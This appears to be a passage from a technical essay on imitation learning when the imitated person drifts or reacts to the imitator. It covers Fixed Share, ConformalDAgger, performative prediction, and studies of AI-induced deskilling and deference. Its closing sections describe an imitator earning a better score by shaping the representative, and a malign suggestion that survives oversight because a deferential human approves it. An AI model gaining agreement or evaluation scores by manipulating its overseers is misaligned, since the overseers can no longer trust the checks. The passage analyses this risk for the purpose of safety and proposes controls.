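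Fixed Share recovers from a change much faster than an ordinary mixture. Suppose the representative refers 10% of the first 5,000 requests and 20% of later ones. After the first 5,000, an ordinary mixture gives the 20% policy so little weight that the policy needs about 4,100 more requests to match the weight of the 10% policy. Under Fixed Share, no policy's weight falls below c/k, which is one in a billion here, so the 20% policy catches up after fewer than 500 requests on average. For the same reason, the expected total error is at most 21.7 nats over any 1,000 replies during which the representative does not change.

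The bound on the imitator's extra loss can be lower for gradual drift than for the same number of arbitrary switches. Koolen and de Rooij arrange the policies along a line and treat short moves as more likely than long ones. Suppose the policies are referral rates spaced 0.01 apart, and the representative drifts from 10% to 20% in ten such moves over 10,000 requests. With the best choice of parameters, their bound is 86 nats, compared with 130 for Fixed Share with a hundred policies. Rounding the rate to the nearest policy adds less than 1 nat. The 86-nat bound applies only if the imitator knows the starting rate, but it does not depend on the number of policies.

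A representative who returns to an old policy, for instance at the end of every quarter, can also be easier to follow. Koolen and de Rooij mention the Mixing Past Posteriors algorithm, which has to identify each policy only once. This does not help with a successor, whose policy the algorithm has not seen before. If a person's policy has a prior weight as low as Christiano guessed, identifying an unrelated successor's policy could be as hard as identifying the first person's. Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm also requires a finite class, though *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) extends the approach to infinite ones.

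### Why a cautious imitator would keep asking

A small prior weight w on the true policy is manageable for a mixture because the mixture's bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. But the cautious imitator's query bound grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w. In the example with 10 switches, w is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the query bound is of order 10⁴⁰⁰ and guarantees nothing over 10,000 steps.

A tighter proof would not remove the problem. At any step, the representative might keep to the old policy or switch to a new one right now. The hypotheses for these cases have all made the same predictions so far, so the record gives no evidence against an immediate switch. Each hypothesis with an immediate switch keeps about a billionth of the weight of the hypothesis without one. To keep the true sequence in the top set with high probability, α has to be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which also admits all of the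 immediate-switch hypotheses. The imitator then acts alone only to the extent that all million policies agree on the next reply. If each possible reply is ruled out by at least one policy, the imitator queries every time. It can stop querying only if its prior makes a sudden change extremely unlikely.

### When the choice depends on everything so far

Treating the whole history as the state keeps the policy fixed, but it can make the policy impossible to learn. Suppose each client message is one of four equally likely kinds. The representative sends standard replies to the first 19 messages, then grants or refuses a discount according to an arbitrary rule about their exact sequence. There are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, possible sequences, and an imitator can't infer the decision for one from the decisions for others.

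Lazzati and Metelli used a construction of this kind to prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. A record with one correspondence fewer than there are sequences still misses at least 37% of the sequences on average. Even with exact knowledge of how clients respond to every reply, the imitator has to guess the decisions for the missing sequences. It is wrong half the time, so its expected total variation distance from the representative is at least 0.18. Collecting a record of that size at a thousand correspondences a day would take about 750,000 years.

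This is consistent with the bound by Foster and colleagues. The class of all such rules contains the representative's rule, so realizability holds, but the logarithm of the class size is about 190 billion. If a person uses the history in a simple pattern, a far smaller class may contain their rule. Designers who enlarge the class to cover every possible kind of change lose the advantage of a smaller class.

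Lazzati and Metelli found that imitation needs far less data when the engineers know the reward and want only to match the distribution of total rewards. The mismatch is measured by sorting both sets of totals and averaging the gaps between them. For this goal, the imitator needs to remember only the current state, the step number and a rounded total of the rewards so far. If the engineers also know how the environment responds, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the horizon. For 20 steps worth up to 1 point each, achieving an average gap of 1 point with 99% confidence takes about 1,800 demonstrations, ignoring constants.

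In a test on 50 small random problems with history-dependent experts, behavior cloning given only the current state had an error of 0.099 after 20 demonstrations and 0.068 after 10,000. With the reward so far as an additional input, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.005 over the same increase in demonstrations. When the expert's policy depended only on the current state, cloning from the current state alone was slightly better.

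### Noticing a change from occasional answers

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, do not model how the human might change. Their robot predicts the human's next action, such as a hand position, and puts an interval around the prediction. It widens the interval when the human's actions fall outside and narrows it when they fall inside. If q is the distance from the prediction to the edge of the interval, the update after each observed action is

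new q = old q + (g/p) × (miss − 0.1).

Here "miss" is 1 if the action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, 0.1 is the intended share of misses, g is a step size, and p is the probability of observing the human's action at that step. If the robot does not observe an action, q stays the same, and dividing by p makes up for these skipped updates. With g at 0.15 and p at 0.2, a miss raises q by 0.675 and a hit lowers it by 0.075. These changes balance when one action in ten is a miss.

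With the ConformalDAgger method, the robot requests help when its prediction interval becomes too wide. The human also intervenes occasionally without being asked, which can reveal that the robot's predictions are out of date even when the interval is narrow.

The coverage guarantee makes no assumption about how the human behaves. For constant g and p, the expected share of misses over T steps differs from 0.1 by at most

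(B + g/p) / (gT),

where B is the largest possible prediction error. With B equal to 1 and the numbers above, the difference is at most 0.12 over 100 steps and 0.0012 over 10,000. Zhao and colleagues state the bound for every run, but it can hold only on average over which steps receive an answer. If by chance no answers arrived, q would never move and every step could be a miss. They acknowledge that real deployments are too short for a long-run guarantee to settle the matter. Their algorithm also resets q at the start of each episode.

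In one simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to the expert's preferred location, which changed partway through 15 rounds of deployment. The main baseline was EnsembleDAgger, which queries the expert when several networks disagree and a classifier also predicts a departure from the expert's behavior.

| After the expert's switch | ConformalDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with expert feedback (about 20% before for ConformalDAgger) | about 60% | about 30% |
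| Highest miss rate | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Miss rate in later rounds | 0.2 | 0.4 |

ConformalDAgger also learned the new goal faster. EnsembleDAgger probably reacted less because networks trained on the same old recordings can all make similar wrong predictions about what the expert now wants. When the expert did not change, the methods performed about equally well. The results depend on how wide the interval has to be before the robot asks for help. At the lowest setting, the robot asked for help 70% to 80% of the time with both methods, even before the expert switched goals.

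Zhao and colleagues then tested a real robot arm with seven joints. A person gave 50 demonstrations of wiping a line off a whiteboard with a straight stroke, then changed to a zigzag. Under ConformalDAgger, the robot requested a total of about 35 time steps of human control over 25 deployments, clearly more than with a person who kept wiping straight. Under EnsembleDAgger, requests rose only slightly. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot produced a more distinct zigzag, though this comparison relies on visual inspection of the paths. The robot kept only the most recent 6,000 examples for training, which helps it forget an old habit but would also erase a rare one that still mattered.

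Even perfect long-run coverage is much weaker than a bound on trajectory distributions. An interval that contained every possible action 90% of the time and no actions the other 10% would meet a 90% coverage target without predicting anything. Misses can also cluster. In 10,000 steps, all 1,000 permitted misses could come right after the human changes. If misses instead occurred independently at each step, 88% of 20-step episodes would contain at least one.

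Unlike a bound on total variation distance, coverage also does not limit the probability of a collision, because an interval can contain both the human's path around an obstacle and the robot's path into it.

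## Humans who react to the imitator

Fixed Share and ConformalDAgger track a person who changes, whatever the cause. If the imitator causes the change, each new version of the imitator may change the person again. It also becomes unclear which version of the person the imitator should match.

### The fairness condition

Cohen and colleagues assume away such effects in two of their five theorems. Their setting includes a query record of whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the action at each step. An environment is fair if what happens next does not depend on this record, and a demonstrator is fair if their choices do not depend on it.

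The two theorems bound the KL divergence over whole histories and the probability of bad events. Both build on the bound of 1 + q for each of the imitator's choices, where q is the query probability. Fairness guarantees the two conditions needed to extend that bound to a whole correspondence: the representative chooses in the same way regardless of who wrote the earlier emails, and the clients' behavior cancels, as it does in the proof for behavior cloning.

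Without fairness, a correspondence can be infinitely more likely under the imitator than under the representative. Suppose some clients post their emails online, but only when they find out that a program wrote them. This event has probability zero under the representative, but it can happen under the imitator even if every email is word for word what the representative would have written.

Milder reactions also add up. Suppose a client leaves with probability 1% after an email from the representative and 5% after the same email from a program. Over 20 emails, the representative keeps 82% of clients and a perfect imitator keeps 36%. The total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is at least 0.46, even though both choose words in the same way. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear what imitation accomplishes in such an environment.

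The representative can also be unfair. Suppose the representative used to answer a hundred emails a day and now answers only the five hard ones that the program forwards. This alone does not violate fairness, because a fixed policy can treat hard emails differently from easy ones. Fairness fails if the representative would have answered the same hard email differently had they also answered the other 95. For example, the representative may have forgotten the price list for lack of practice, or stopped checking facts because the program seems to do well without supervision.

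The other three theorems do not need fairness, because Cohen and colleagues let a policy depend on the query record. A representative who grows careless after a month of few queries can still follow a single fixed policy. Realizability requires the class to contain that policy, including its reaction to the program. The imitator's choices then converge to those of the careless representative, which is a success by the standard of these theorems.

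### Which person to match

A company could aim to match a representative who never worked with the program. Records from before the program's introduction describe such a representative, and the program can't alter those records. But they don't cover products launched since, and after a few years the company may have no employees left who work without the program and could supply new records.

It could also aim to match the representative as they are now. New records are easy to collect and up to date, but they reflect any carelessness the program has caused.

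Retraining on new records then changes the program, which may change the representative again. If this process converges, it reaches a fixed point, where the program matches the representative who works with it.

### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such fixed points. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The distribution of data therefore depends on which model is deployed. A model is performatively stable if no other model in the class has a lower expected loss on the data that results from deploying it. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model.

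A program with a single parameter shows how this works. Let x be the share of discount requests that the program refers to a manager. Without the program, the representative refers 10%. Suppose that every referral by the program makes referring seem more normal, so that the representative refers a share of

0.1 + 0.5x.

Behavior cloning on new records sets x to the representative's current rate. The first version learns 10% from the old records, after which the representative refers 15%. The second version learns 15%, and the representative moves to 17.5%. The rates continue through 18.8% and 19.4% toward 20%, where the program imitates the representative perfectly but the representative refers twice as many clients as before.

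Now suppose the representative worries about overloading the manager and overreacts, referring a share of 0.1 − 1.5x, or nothing if this is negative. The first version again refers 10%, so the representative stops referring. The second version learns never to refer, and the representative goes back to 10%. Retraining alternates between these two versions forever. If the imitator referred exactly 4%, the representative would too, but any deviation from 4% grows by half in each round.

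The outcome depends on how strongly the person reacts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the reaction is weak enough and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. In this example, with squared error as the loss, the reaction is weak enough if a change in the program's rate moves the representative's rate by a smaller amount. The representative's rate moves 0.5 times as much as the program's in the first case and 1.5 times as much in the second. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. If the representative referred every request whenever the program referred fewer than half, and none otherwise, there would be no stable point to converge to.

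Slower retraining can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 survey, describes a method that penalizes large changes between versions. If each new version moves only halfway to the overreacting representative's current rate, the program's rate goes from 10% to 5%, 3.75% and 4.06%, and settles at 4%. But this does not help if the representative reacts strongly in the same direction as the program. With a rate of 0.1 + 1.5x, smaller steps only delay the point at which both refer every client.

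A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the original theorem does not cover it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the network's predictions rather than directly on its weights, so two networks with different weights but the same predictions have the same effect on people.

Another limitation of the basic theory, when applied to people, is that Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. A representative who has fallen out of practice under one version of the program will not regain the skill on the day the company reinstalls an older version.

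### Evidence that people change

How much this matters depends on how strongly people react. Cohen has argued informally that the computer is not among the most important causes of a person's behavior, so it should not make the person much harder to model. Several recent studies measured how AI systems affect people's behavior, mostly using systems that advise people rather than imitate a particular person.

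The closest case to a representative who loses practice comes from colonoscopy, where some doctors use AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. It compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced the system with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

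The comparison was not randomized. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, that adjusting for the known differences may not have been enough, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Its literature search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills after using AI.

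A newer and larger study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
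|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ranges from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. All doctors went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning over the two years could have hidden a loss of skill among the beginners.

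Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided work got worse. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and the effect may fade after that. A representative who answers queries while a program handles everything else is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

Randomized experiments give stronger evidence about causes, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. In their second experiment, with 585 people analyzed, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Their first experiment found a larger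 gap, 57% against 74%, but the way they excluded weak participants may have inflated it.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so that choice may not have caused the difference. The session took about 15 minutes, and the control group got more practice, so the experiment does not show whether experts lose a skill they already have. In a longer trial by Bastani and colleagues, which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes, roughly 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics, some with GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse on an exam without it.

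If an imitator sends its hardest cases to a person, it matters even more whether that person still thinks independently when the imitator has already suggested an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people about small visual details in films, using questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). In one of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI for advice.

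Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones did not reduce this effect. In one experiment with no money at stake, access to AI lowered the share of questions people declined to answer from 32% to 2%. With payments, and a reminder of them before every question, access lowered that share from 41% to 8%, and the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 16%. The effect was about as large in another experiment, where the advice appeared without being requested. Access to the advice was randomly assigned, so it clearly caused the difference. However, the rate of wrong advice was artificial, and people have less reason to defer on subjects they know well.

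If the email program shows the representative its own draft whenever it makes a query, the draft may influence the answer. A malign hypothesis that the query should have exposed could then survive because the representative approved its suggestion. The company could reduce this risk by asking for the representative's reply before showing the draft.

People can also pick up an AI system's habits without noticing. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), since extended with data up to April 2026, covers 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. It compares the frequency of words that ChatGPT prefers with a weighted combination of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science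 and technology podcasts than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common.

The rise among podcast hosts began only when ChatGPT came out, but nobody assigned the hosts to use it, so the rise could have another cause. Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When people described new pictures aloud after a three-minute break, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that the chatbot's word choice affected people's, but not whether the effect lasts longer than a few minutes.

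What later happened to "delve" resembles the case of the representative who overreacts. After the word became known as a sign of AI writing, its use in science and technology podcasts fell to 15% below the predicted level. Newer versions of ChatGPT also use it much less. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent anchor for training language models, because it now contains some patterns from the models' output.

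Not every study finds an effect. In a randomized trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did little better than chance at telling from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They could still have missed small changes.

### Agreement that comes from influence

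These effects are a safety problem if a company judges the program by how well it matches the representative's later behavior. If the representative accepts every suggestion, any program gets a perfect score, including one that suggests promising features that do not exist. Every program is then performatively stable, in the terms of Perdomo and colleagues.

Influence can improve the score even without such deference. A model's performative risk is its loss on the data it gives rise to, as distinct from its loss on a fixed set of data. In the example of the representative who refers a share of 0.1 + 0.5x when the program refers a share x, both refer 20% at the stable point, so the match is perfect and the average log loss is 0.50. If the program refers only 5.5%, the representative refers 12.8% and the match is worse, but the log loss falls to 0.42 because the representative's decisions have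 become more predictable.

A defender of imitation can reply that training on past records doesn't reward a policy for making humans easier to predict. The records are already complete, so no policy can change them, and behavior cloning selects whichever policy fits them best. This is an advantage over a system that learns to maximize later approval or agreement.

The reply still holds for each separate round of retraining, since each round fits records that already exist. In one example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the stable point is the same however strongly the predictions influence the data, so retraining does not exploit the influence. But retraining does not limit the influence either. In the first example, the representative's referral rate doubled although no round of training rewarded the program for changing it. Retraining also does not account for any harm the influence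 does to accuracy, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* mentions a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

The reply fails if engineers test several versions on real correspondence and keep the one with the lowest log loss. They would choose the version that refers 5.5% over the one that refers 20%, so their selection would reward influence even though the training of each version did not. The reply also does not cover influence that is already in the records. A program that faithfully imitates a persuasive representative will also persuade clients, possibly thousands at a time.

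Asking the representative whether the program does a good job is not a conclusive test, because the program may have changed what the representative considers good. Perdomo and colleagues give recommendations that shape people's preferences as one example of performative predictions.

A company could keep a randomly chosen group of employees from seeing the program's replies and measure how well the program agrees with them. The program could not raise this score by changing the colleagues who use it, and the difference between the two groups would show how much it had changed its users. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies the related problem of detecting from a stream of data whether a model's predictions are causing the data to drift. Neither method shows whether a change is for the worse, since the employees who use the program may have grown careless or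 may have learned something from it that the others still get wrong.
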